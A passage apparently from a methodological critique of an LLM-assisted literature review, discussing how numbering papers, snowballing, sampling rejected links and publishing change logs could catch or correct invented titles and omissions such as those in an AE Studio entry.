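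As another safeguard, Zhang and colleagues had the students arrange numbers that stood for the papers. Software then restored the exact titles and rejected any tree that left out a paper or included one twice. Zhang and colleagues used numbers because retyped titles were the main source of missing papers. The same method would suit an LLM, since a model that handles only numbers can't invent a title. It would probably have prevented the errors in the AE Studio entry, but it wouldn't prevent a model from misplacing or misdescribing a paper.

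Snowballing has the clearest measured benefit here for finding missed papers, since it added six candidates to De la Torre-López and colleagues' 44. Arb Research sensibly read everything the LLM kept, but the team does not report how many links this moved or removed, so the value of that step is unknown. The team also does not report reading a sample of what the filter rejected.

Anyone could now check what the review left out, because the 3,300 candidate links are public. The review excluded at least 2,500 of them. If a specialist read 200 of these at random and found four that belonged, the review would be missing about 50 of the works it had collected, though the true number could be about 15 to 125. The sample would also show whether the wrongly omitted works shared a subject or format, which matters more for a map than the total.

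Corrections need to reach the people who used the version with the errors. The AE Studio entry is now correct on the website, but a copy of the list made before the fix would still have the invented titles. A continuously updated review would need a record of changes, like the one OpenAlex published for its topics, so that people who had built on an earlier version could see which entries to replace.
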